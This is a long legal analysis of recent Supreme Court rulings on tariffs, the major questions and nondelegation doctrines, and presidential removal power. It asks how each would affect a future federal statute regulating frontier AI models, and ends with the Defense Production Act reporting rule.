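The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the President economic powers, including the power to "regulate ... importation" of foreign property, in a national emergency that arises from an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on those words to impose tariffs. The tariffs were 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

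The government collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, by the law professor Ronald Levin in The Regulatory Review. It told the Supreme Court that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and could support trade deals worth $15 trillion. These figures helped the challengers because Roberts cited them as evidence of how much power the President was claiming.

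The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. The justices disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine was relevant.

| Justices | Result | Use of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Tariffs unlawful | Relied on it, along with an ordinary reading of the statute |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Tariffs unlawful | Relied only on ordinary interpretation |
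| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Tariffs lawful | Would not apply it to foreign affairs, and thought the statute clear enough anyway |

All six justices in the majority joined Roberts's ordinary reading of the statute. Many federal laws let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can regulate the trading of shares but cannot tax it. The 1977 Act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. When Congress lets the President set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits like a maximum rate, an expiry date or a required investigation. Kagan counted 99 combinations of actions and transactions in the provision, and the 98 not in dispute raised no revenue.

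Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett added that the President needed clear authorization and did not have it. No president had imposed a tariff under the Act in almost fifty years. If Trump's reading were right, a president could avoid all the limits in the ordinary tariff laws by declaring an emergency, and the government argued that courts could not review that declaration. The government also argued that Congress writes emergency laws broadly on purpose, but Roberts had rejected the same argument in the student loan case.

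Justice Kavanaugh's dissent relied mostly on history. President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on most imports in 1971, and an appeals court upheld it under an older statute that also used the words "regulate ... importation". In 1976 the Supreme Court let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Kavanaugh concluded that Congress must have known what the "regulate" wording could mean when it used it again in 1977. He also found it odd that a president could block all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. Roberts answered that a tariff is a tax, not a milder kind of ban.

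The government is now refunding importers. The President has reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and opponents are challenging those too.

### What makes a question major

In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University who had filed a brief in the case, compares the opinions. He concludes that the doctrine applies only when the government claims a power it has not used under that statute before, the power transforms the role that Congress gave the agency or official, and the power has great economic and political significance.

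Some lower courts have applied the major questions doctrine based on significance alone. In a separate opinion in *West Virginia*, Justice Gorsuch suggested that political significance, or a rule requiring billions of dollars of private spending, could be enough. Sarinsky points out that $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion. Under Gorsuch's test, the cost of computing and testing alone could make an AI rule a major question.

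Sarinsky counts at least five justices, and probably six, who would require all three conditions. To reach that count, he has to include Kagan's group, which rejects the doctrine but would presumably vote against using it whenever a condition was missing. His count is therefore a sensible prediction of votes, but it is not a binding rule, because no part of the tariff decision about the doctrine had a majority and Roberts never wrote that every condition was necessary. Lower courts still have to follow *West Virginia*, in which a majority considered all three conditions without making each one a requirement.

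Kavanaugh considers much the same facts in a different order. In his view, a court should look for clear authorization whenever an action has great economic and political significance. The court then considers whether the power is new, how the government has read the statute, whether the action fits the agency's expertise, and whether the statutory language is obscure. An agency regulating AI through a familiar power could avoid the major questions doctrine altogether on Sarinsky's account, but on Kavanaugh's it would have to show clear authorization, though the power's familiarity would help.

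### How clear Congress has to be

Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule, under which the government loses unless Congress clearly granted the extraordinary power. He compares Congress to someone who appoints an agent and relies on old cases about agents and corporations. In one from 1786, Parliament had let a company of English knife-makers regulate its members, and the company seized some badly made forks. The court held that seizing property was an extraordinary power that Parliament had to grant expressly.

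Barrett thinks the major questions doctrine is part of the ordinary reading of statutes. In the student loan case, she imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. An overnight trip to an amusement park would fit that instruction literally, but most people would think the babysitter had gone too far. They might think differently if the parent had left tickets to the park on the counter. Barrett wants judges to read statutes with the same common sense and to remember that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. She would not reject the most natural reading of a statute just because Congress could have been more explicit.

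Gorsuch replied that the trip fits the parent's words. In his view, it seems wrong only because people expect a babysitter to get clear permission for something so unusual, and that expectation is his rule. Shugerman (2023), writing about *Biden v. Nebraska*, also thought that Gorsuch's account described the doctrine more accurately than what he called Barrett's "pseudo-textualism". The tobacco case partly supports each side. The definition of a drug favored the agency, as Gorsuch notes, but the agency's past statements and the later tobacco laws are the kind of context Barrett would consider.

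Kagan reads the words in context, with some common sense about how Congress usually delegates, and sees no need for a special rule. In her view, the Court used the major questions doctrine in the power plant and student loan cases to take away powers that Congress had meant to give agencies. Gorsuch claimed that she had all but adopted the doctrine in the tariff case, and she replied that she was not a convert.

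The disagreement has mattered more since *Loper Bright*, because courts now look for the best reading of a statute in every case. A judge might think an AI statute probably lets a regulator require licenses, but still have real doubts. The regulator should then win under Barrett's approach, because its reading is the best one, but lose under Gorsuch's, because Congress was not clear.

Sarinsky thinks at least five justices, and perhaps eight, are closer to Barrett than to Gorsuch on the major questions doctrine. The five are Roberts, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. Roberts's place among them is the least certain, but he quoted Barrett's student loan opinion three times and cited none of Gorsuch's opinions on the doctrine. The count of eight is hard to accept because it includes Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine, which he called a "thumb on the scale", makes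 a difference only when the government's reading would otherwise win, and this is close to Gorsuch's rule.

Justices with a milder theory of the major questions doctrine do not always vote against the government less often. Sarinsky notes that Barrett and Gorsuch are the only current justices who have sided against the government in every recent major questions case.

Even Gorsuch would have accepted "tax on imported goods" in place of "tariff". Kavanaugh thought Gorsuch's approach still came too close to demanding magic words, since Congress can authorize something clearly without naming it.

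### The foreign-affairs exception

Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. He argued that Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad powers in this area because it cannot predict what a crisis will require. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), where a law allowing "necessary and appropriate force" after the September 11 attacks let the military detain an American who had fought for the Taliban, even though the law did not mention detention.

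Gorsuch accepted a narrower exception, under which the doctrine might apply with less force when the President also has constitutional power of his own, such as command of the armed forces. But the government had conceded that the President has no such power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch also worried that Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limit, since climate change and the pandemic were international problems too. Roberts likewise refused to make an exception for tariffs, but he did not decide how the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers.

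Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not use the major questions doctrine in a foreign-affairs case: the three dissenters, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who never use it. He said it remains open whether the doctrine applies in such cases. The count would help the government less than it seems to, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs without relying on the doctrine.

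An AI regulator might invoke the exception for a rule that keeps advanced models away from hostile governments. The exception would be harder to apply to safety tests for models sold to American customers. Many AI rules serve both purposes, so a court would probably have to decide how closely a rule must relate to foreign affairs to qualify.

### Whether the doctrine has weakened

Levin believes the tariff case made the major questions doctrine less important. He sees no sign that Roberts would have decided any question about the statute differently without the doctrine. He also thinks Barrett's support for it has become "nominal at best", because her version is now just ordinary statutory interpretation.

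Kavanaugh, by contrast, was confident that in an ordinary case most of the justices would have upheld the tariffs. Levin's account is more convincing because six justices signed the part of the opinion that used only ordinary interpretation.

Levin's prediction about future cases is more doubtful. Only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine against the tariffs, but the three dissenters also accept it for domestic policy, and one of them, Kavanaugh, described himself as a strong proponent. Safety rules for AI companies in the United States are mostly domestic policy, so six justices will probably take the doctrine seriously when reviewing them, even if they disagree about how much clarity it requires.

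Gorsuch gave the fullest argument for a strong version of the major questions doctrine. He argued that presidents and agencies have a strong incentive to look for new powers in old or vague laws. If a court accepts their reading, Congress usually must pass another law to take the power back, and the President can veto that law. A mistake in the government's favor is therefore much harder to correct than a mistake against it. Gorsuch also values the slowness of legislation, because laws that need broad support tend to last and people can plan around them.

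The argument about vetoes is strong, but it assumes that Congress can act when a court has read a statute too narrowly. In *West Virginia*, Kagan argued that members of Congress often know too little to regulate a technical subject in detail and cannot anticipate how it will change. Both points are true of frontier AI. Barrett objects on other grounds. She sees no good reason for judges to make it harder for Congress to give an agency a power that the Constitution lets Congress give.

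### Old statutes and new ones

In the Court's best-known major questions cases, the government had found a large new power in an old statute.

| Case | Statute | First claim of the power | Power claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown & Williamson* | 1938 | 1996 | Regulate cigarettes as drugs |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* | 1944 | 2020 | Ban evictions to control disease |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* | 1970 | 2021 | Require vaccination or testing at work |
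| *West Virginia* | 1970 | 2015 | Move electricity production away from coal |
| *Nebraska* | 2003 | 2022 | Cancel student debt |
| *Learning Resources* | 1977 | 2025 | Impose tariffs in an emergency |

The shortest gap is 19 years. Kavanaugh called stopping this kind of move the doctrine's "most prominent work". An agency that tried to license AI models under a 1950s statute would fit the pattern well, and the attempt to use the Defense Production Act for AI raises the same problem.

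If Congress wrote a statute for frontier AI, the agency's power would be new, so the agency could not have ignored it for fifty years. If Congress had created the agency to regulate AI, it would also be hard to say that doing so transformed the agency's role. Two of Sarinsky's three conditions would then be missing, however much the rules cost. Under Kavanaugh's approach, cost alone could raise the question, but a new statute would help show that Congress had clearly authorized the rules. For Barrett, the decision to set up an AI regulator and pay for expert staff could be evidence of authorization, like the tickets on the counter in her babysitter example.

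*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) also supports this view. The Court allowed a vaccine rule for millions of healthcare workers on the same day that it blocked the one for general workplaces. The health department had relied on a general power to set safety conditions for hospitals and other facilities that receive federal money. The statute did not mention vaccines, and the department had not required them before, but protecting patients was plainly its job. An AI safety agency could make the same argument for requiring a new kind of test.

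But even a new statute can leave unclear how far the agency's powers extend. In the tariff case, Roberts wrote that a law about a major problem does not necessarily delegate every major power that its words could cover. He was answering an argument about emergency laws, and Gorsuch and Barrett joined him. The same reasoning would apply equally to an AI regulator. Congress might clearly want an agency to make frontier models safer without having decided to let it keep them off the market.

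The Court reached a similar result in 1897, before the doctrine had a name. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads, and had required their rates to be reasonable. The commission concluded that it could set the rates itself, but the Court disagreed. Gorsuch cites the case as an early clear-statement decision, while Barrett thinks the Court simply found that Congress had not intended to give the commission that power. On either reading, a young agency lost a case about the industry it was created to regulate, under a statute written for it. Congress gave the commission power over maximum rates in 1906.

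Gorsuch also cites an 1857 Alabama decision about a town with the power to license liquor sales. The town charged $1,000 for a license, and the court held that this amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly allow. A state case would not bind a federal court, but a developer could cite it to argue that the power to license AI models does not include the power to impose conditions that nobody can meet.

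The Supreme Court has treated a question as major under a recent law at least once, in *King v. Burwell* (2015), which concerned tax credits under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Court refused to defer to the IRS because the question was so important, but independently concluded that the agency was right. Roberts cited the case in the tariff decision. *King* suggests that passing a new AI statute would not stop courts from applying the doctrine, though it might make the government more likely to win.

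The doctrine is therefore unlikely to stop an AI agency from requiring reports, tests or security measures under a statute meant for those things. The agency is more likely to lose in court if it relies on general words, such as a power to prevent unreasonable risk, to impose a drastic measure such as a ban or a licensing system. The risk would be greater still if Congress had debated licensing and rejected it, because a similar history helped the challengers in *West Virginia*. Congress could remove most of the doubt by naming the power in the statute. A clause that let the agency "require a license before release" should satisfy even Gorsuch, though a very broad licensing power could still raise the separate constitutional question of how much power Congress may delegate.

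A new statute's protection would also fade over time. Suppose Congress passed a general AI law in 2027 and the agency first claimed a power to halt training runs in 2045. Developers would argue that nobody had found that power in the law for 18 years, much as the importers argued about tariffs. Kavanaugh replied in his dissent in the tariff case that the President does not lose an emergency power by leaving it unused. An agency that expects to need a drastic power would be safer claiming it soon after the law passes, even if it does not plan to use it for years.

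## How much power Congress may give away, and who controls it

A statute that plainly lets an agency license AI models can still be unconstitutional under the nondelegation doctrine if it gives the agency too much power. The doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. But the Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress must leave the details of carrying out a law to others. It has struck down only two statutes for giving the executive branch too little guidance, both in 1935.

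### The intelligible-principle test

The "intelligible principle" test dates from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set import duties and told the President to adjust them, within limits, to offset differences in production costs between the United States and competing countries. After President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, an importer argued that only Congress could set a tax. The Court upheld the increase because Congress had given the President an intelligible principle to follow.

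In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court explained that the test requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give an agency more guidance when its decisions can affect the whole economy than when it is settling a narrow technical point, such as which grain elevators count as "country" elevators.

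Both 1935 cases concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act, an early New Deal law. In *Panama Refining*, Congress had let the President ban certain shipments of oil without saying when or why he should. In *Schechter Poultry*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades across the country, with only a statement of general aims for reviving the economy to guide him.

Since then the Court has accepted very general standards, including powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it unanimously upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) power to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean that the standards could be neither stricter nor looser than necessary. He also rejected the appeals court's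 view that EPA could cure an overly broad statute by adopting a narrower standard of its own, because an agency that chooses its own limits is still using power that Congress was not allowed to give it. An AI regulator therefore could not make a statute that sets no limits constitutional by promising restraint.

The Court reads phrases like "public interest" in context. In a regulatory statute, the phrase covers only the purposes of that statute, not the general welfare. If Congress, in a law about catastrophic risks, told an AI regulator to protect the public interest, the regulator could not use those words to control the price of chatbots.

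### Gorsuch's stricter test

In his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), joined by Roberts and Thomas, Justice Gorsuch proposed a replacement for the Court's approach to delegation. Congress had required sex offenders to register, and had let the Attorney General decide how far this applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before the law passed. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, upheld the law by reading it to require registration as soon as feasible. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority wanted to.

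Gorsuch would let Congress decide the policy and leave an agency to fill in the details. Congress could also make a rule's application depend on facts the executive finds. And it could give the President more discretion where he already has constitutional power, as in foreign affairs.

Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon, and told the Secretary of Commerce to determine which models do. Gorsuch would probably accept this as fact-finding. He would probably reject a law that told the Secretary only to prevent unreasonable risk, because the Secretary would then decide which risks companies may take.

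His line between policy and detail is hard to apply, though. A compute threshold looks like a detail, but it also determines which companies the law covers. Kagan raised the more basic objection that if Congress could not delegate the registration decision, then "most of Government is unconstitutional."

### The telephone subsidy case

*Consumers' Research* gave the Court a chance to tighten the test. Phone companies earn more in cities than in remote areas, and Congress has long wanted the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make basic service affordable everywhere. Since 1996, carriers that provide interstate service have had to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The fund charged carriers $8.4 billion in 2024. Each quarter the FCC sets the rate by dividing the fund's expected costs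 by the carriers' expected revenue. The rate for early 2022 was 25.2 percent, so a carrier expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million.

The challengers, led by a nonprofit called Consumers' Research, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax it delegates. Kagan, writing for six justices, answered that the Court had refused in 1928 and 1989 to make a special rule for taxes. She also thought a cap was a poor test of whether Congress had limited an agency's power. Under the challengers' rule, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but could not rely on strict limits that weren't numerical.

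The majority found that the statute limits both how much the FCC may collect and what the money may be used for. The FCC must collect an amount "sufficient" for its programs, which Kagan read as both a minimum and a maximum, because collecting far more than the programs need would also violate the instruction. The statute also names the groups to help and requires a subsidized service to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers.

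The ruling's reasoning about changing technology is especially useful for AI. Congress had described universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC should update as technology advances. The challengers thought this let the FCC redefine the program as it liked. Kagan replied that a program limited to landlines would have become obsolete long ago, and that the FCC could change the services but not the criteria for choosing them. Congress could presumably let an AI regulator update its tests and thresholds in the same way, provided the statute specified which risks those tests and thresholds had to address.

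The FCC kept its program but lost some discretion over which services it could fund. Congress had said only that the agency "shall consider" several of the criteria, and the dissent thought the FCC could therefore trade one off against another. The majority used its own judgment, as *Loper Bright* requires, and treated the criteria as separate requirements, a reading the government had also accepted. Under that reading, the FCC cannot fund a service that fails any one of them. A court might save a broad AI statute in the same way, by treating factors that Congress told the regulator to consider as conditions it must meet.

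### Private bodies

The challengers also objected to the role of the Universal Service Administrative Company, a nonprofit owned by an association of carriers. It runs the fund and estimates its costs, and the challengers said this gave a private company power over other companies' bills.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Congress then passed another law, under which coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency decided whether to adopt them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

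The Supreme Court found the telephone fund closer to the 1940 case. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. The company submits its cost estimates at least 60 days before each quarter, and the FCC can revise them before it sets the rate. The challengers called this a rubber stamp because the FCC seldom changes the figures. The majority thought it was enough that the estimates have no effect until the FCC approves them, even if it does so readily. A law that licensed private verifiers of AI models would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if the regulator made the final decisions.

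The appeals court had ruled against the FCC on the different theory that the two delegations were unconstitutional together even if each was lawful alone. The majority rejected this too, reasoning that the rule against agencies making laws and the rule against private companies exercising government power address different problems, so coming close to breaking both is not a violation.

### What the other opinions would change

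Justice Jackson, who joined the majority, doubted in a separate opinion that the Constitution contains any independent rule against delegating power to private bodies. If the Court adopted her view, Congress would have more freedom to rely on outside auditors.

Justice Kavanaugh, who also joined the majority, suggested that the intelligible-principle test has lasted partly because nobody has agreed on a workable alternative. He thought the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference had already eased many concerns about broad delegations. He was more troubled by delegations to independent agencies, because no elected official answers for what they do.

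Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. They considered the payments a tax and would have required Congress to set a rate or at least a cap. Their rule could affect an AI regulator that charged developers for its running costs, if a court classed the charge as a tax. Under the majority's approach, Congress could authorize charges sufficient to cover those costs without setting a rate or cap.

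The case did not fully test the majority's commitment to the old doctrine. As The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Delays Delegation's Reckoning for Another Day* points out, the challengers never asked the Court to overturn the mid-century decisions behind it.

The justices passed up another opportunity on 22 June 2026, when they declined to hear a challenge to an EPA rule on hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 requires an 85 percent cut by 2036 but leaves EPA to divide the shrinking allowances among companies. A refrigerant company argued that this was a legislative choice. The Court gave no explanation (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The case did not concern EPA's wider power over greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act.

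The Court's refusal to hear a case does not decide whether the lower court was right. Hearing a case takes four votes, so if all three dissenters from *Consumers' Research* wanted this one, they evidently did not have a fourth. They may not all have wanted it, because Congress had fixed the total cut itself, which makes the law a poor example of an unlimited delegation. The Court had also declined in 2024 to hear *Allstates*, a challenge to the main workplace-safety statute.

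### The end of independent commissions

For most of the last century, Congress could reduce the risk of a broad delegation by giving the power to an independent commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the standard example. It has five members with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. By statute, the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court approved this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the same day it decided *Schechter Poultry*.

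In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not allege any of the grounds for removal listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court ruled 6–3 that he could fire them and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it for him. He relied on debates in the First Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a fired postmaster. In 1935 the Court had described the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts answered that an agency exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in court, and that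 the FTC does all three.

An AI commission that wrote rules for frontier models and fined developers for breaking them would be in the same position. *Slaughter* changes little for the three pending frontier bills, because the President could already dismiss the Secretary of Commerce. But it rules out the main alternative, an expert commission with some independence from the White House, so the President now controls, in practice, any broad power Congress delegates to an AI regulator.

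A president who disliked one developer could press the regulator to find that developer's models dangerous, and could replace officials who refused. The regulator would still have to follow notice-and-comment procedures and justify its findings in court. Those checks work less well against inaction, such as a decision not to investigate a company friendly to the president.

### Sotomayor's dissent

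Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and leaves the matter to Congress and the President. More than a dozen presidents had accepted independent agencies, and Congress had created dozens of them in reliance on the Court's assurance that they were lawful. She also denied that these agencies were out of control, since presidents usually choose the chair and influence the budget, and the FTC's priorities had changed with each recent administration.

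Her account of the consequences is relevant to AI. She expects the President to gain control of agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses a dangerous technology. She also points out that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. A law can require seats for both parties, but a president can now fire every member from the opposing party, and long terms no longer guarantee that members stay long enough to build up expertise.

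Roberts replied that an independent agency is still political. In his view, independence mostly increases Congress's influence and makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. Voters can hardly assess a technical judgment, such as whether a model passed a safety test, so his argument is weaker for such judgments than for decisions about how much risk the public should accept in return for better models.

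### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court preserved the independence of one agency, the Federal Reserve. The President had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over unproven allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court ruled 5–4 that her legal protection from removal is constitutional. According to Marianas Variety's *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook but expands presidential powers*, Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the three liberal justices.

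The protection may be less secure than it looks. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* explains that the Court did not decide whether the President may eventually remove Cook for cause. The Court said only that the answer depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

An AI regulator could not easily claim the same exception, which rests on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. Those banks influenced monetary policy and were never fully under the President's control. Technology regulation has no comparable history. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify if the founders knew that some work needs protection from politics. An advocate of an independent AI agency would ask the same question, but only three justices have shown any sympathy for it.

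### What Congress can still do

Congress could create an independent body without executive power. Roberts accepted that agencies that only assist Congress may fall outside the rule, and he cited an earlier distinction between bringing lawsuits and gathering information. An institute that tested frontier models and reported the results to Congress might therefore have leaders the President could not fire, but it could not license models or penalize developers.

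For agencies that do regulate, the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other options. Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners before the agency acts, which would let the Senate block action by refusing to confirm nominees. It could also require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the minority party had to agree. Both requirements would slow the agency down, and the supermajority rule would do little if the President had fired the minority members.

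*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may protect an agency's lower-ranking officers and civil servants from dismissal. For AI regulation, this could matter as much as the rule about commissioners, because employees would do most of the work of running and interpreting the safety tests.

Congress should also consider what happens if a court rejects a clause protecting an agency's members from removal. The Supreme Court usually strikes out the clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. Legislators who agreed to a powerful AI commission only because it was independent could then end up with one that keeps its powers but is no longer independent. They could guard against this by providing that the commission's broadest powers lapse if its members lose their protection.

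### Gorsuch's call to revive the limits

Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but wrote a solo concurrence about what should follow. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought the President would not control them, but now he does. Gorsuch was particularly worried about the combined effect of these powers, because a company that has lost favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but not a second agency's new rule and a third agency's prosecution as well.

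As in the tariff case, he doubted that Congress could override a veto to take the powers back. He concluded that the Court had helped create the problem and should fix it by enforcing the nondelegation and major questions doctrines, the rule against vague laws, and the right to a jury. Reason, a libertarian magazine, adds to these the courts' practice since 2024 of interpreting statutes independently.

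Gorsuch's concurrence was partly an appeal to the dissenters, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who say that Congress gave these agencies so much power because they were independent. He argued that the choice is now between letting presidents use all that power and limiting it. A stricter delegation doctrine is difficult for the dissenters to accept because it would also restrict ordinary departments that have always answered to the President. None of them has suggested that *Slaughter* changed their view of delegation.

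### What the votes suggest for an AI statute

| Justices | *Gundy* (2019) | *Consumers' Research* (2025) | *Slaughter* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | Stricter test | Delegation invalid | President may remove |
| Alito | Upheld the law, open to a stricter test | Delegation invalid | President may remove |
| Roberts | Stricter test | Delegation valid | President may remove |
| Kavanaugh | Did not take part | Delegation valid | President may remove |
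| Barrett | Not yet on the Court | Delegation valid | President may remove |
| Kagan, Sotomayor | Upheld the law | Delegation valid | President may not remove |
| Jackson | Not yet on the Court | Delegation valid | President may not remove |

Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito would need two more votes to strike down a frontier AI statute for giving an agency too little guidance, most plausibly from two of Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026) suggests that all six conservatives may be moving in that direction, but the evidence is thin. Roberts called the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract", but he was explaining why the agency exercises executive power and did not say that Congress had given away too much. He is still the most likely of the three to join them,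 since he joined Gorsuch's dissent in 2019.

*Slaughter* could lead Kavanaugh to see less need for a stricter delegation test, the opposite of what Gorsuch hopes. In 2025, Kavanaugh's main remaining worry about delegation was that no elected official controlled the independent agencies, but the President now controls most of them.

A frontier AI statute would probably survive a nondelegation challenge by about the same 6–3 vote if Congress defined the models it covers and the kinds of harm the regulator should prevent. A law that let the regulator make any rule it considered desirable for AI in general would be at greater risk, because AI is used across the economy and the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when it delegates power that broad.

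Even then, the justices would probably try narrowing the statute before striking it down. In a 1980 case about benzene, which causes cancer, four justices read a workplace-safety law to require proof of a significant risk before the government could regulate, partly because a broader reading might have made the delegation unconstitutional. The government lost its benzene limit, but the statute survived. An AI regulator could lose a rule in the same way if it could not show that the risk it acted on was significant.

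Criminal penalties would make the delegation more vulnerable to a challenge. *Gundy* concerned a man convicted of failing to register, and in *Slaughter* Gorsuch objected that agencies can in effect create new crimes by writing rules. If Congress made it a crime to break the regulator's safety rules, a prosecuted developer would have a more sympathetic case than a company contesting a fine. Congress could lower that risk by defining the crimes itself and leaving the regulator to enforce its own rules with civil penalties.

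## Older statutes applied to AI

Without a frontier AI law, the Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to govern AI with statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. They have used, or planned to use, laws on military production, communications, consumer deception, exports and government purchasing. Courts have issued two detailed rulings on the purchasing laws, both in a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic.

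### The Defense Production Act reporting rule

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers to ensure that American industry can meet the country's defense needs. On 30 October 2023, President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 to direct the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing powerful AI models or had very large computing clusters. In January 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September, the bureau proposed a permanent reporting duty.

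The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) required a company to notify the bureau every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The duty also applied to anyone with a closely connected computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. Running at 10^20 operations a second, a cluster would take about twelve days to complete 10^26 operations.

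The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have to describe how it protected its training process and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also have to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The bureau wanted to know, for example, whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons or could copy itself. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying.

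AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule, and no court ever ruled on it.

Critics of the order objected that the Act exists to get things produced for national defense, and that Biden was using it to supervise the safety of commercial products. A court would have started with section 705, which lets the President require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also lets him collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense.

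These words clearly allow the government to demand reports. Under *Loper Bright*, terms such as "appropriate" and "in his discretion" also leave an agency a choice within limits, and a court would probably have upheld the 10^26 threshold as a detail within that choice. It is less clear whether all of the reports had enough to do with national defense.

The bureau argued that manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply good models and whether those models are reliable and secure. That need justifies questions about computing power and cybersecurity, but it is a weaker basis for asking whether a chatbot helps amateurs with biology. The bureau answered that the defense industry must prepare for enemies who misuse these models. A judge could accept this, because the Act's definition of national defense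 includes homeland security. But under the same argument, the government could demand regular safety reports on any product that an enemy could misuse, such as fertilizer, and a judge might not read section 705 that broadly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also helped challengers when it announced the rule, by describing the information as vital for ensuring that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Section 705 lets the government collect information but not set safety standards, so a developer would have quoted the announcement to argue that the bureau's real aim was to regulate safety. Most of the rule would probably still have survived, with the broadest safety questions at the most risk.

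The major questions doctrine would have been a weaker objection, even though the statute was 74 years old, because Commerce had long used section 705 to survey industries about their finances, research and supply chains. Only the subject and the quarterly schedule were new. The cost was also small: at $300 an hour, the 5,000 hours would have cost all the companies together $1.5 million a year. A developer could still have argued that AI safety has great political significance, which might be enough for Justice Gorsuch to apply the doctrine. The developer's case would have been much stronger if Commerce had used the Act to forbid a training run, because section 705 contains no language about prohibiting activities.

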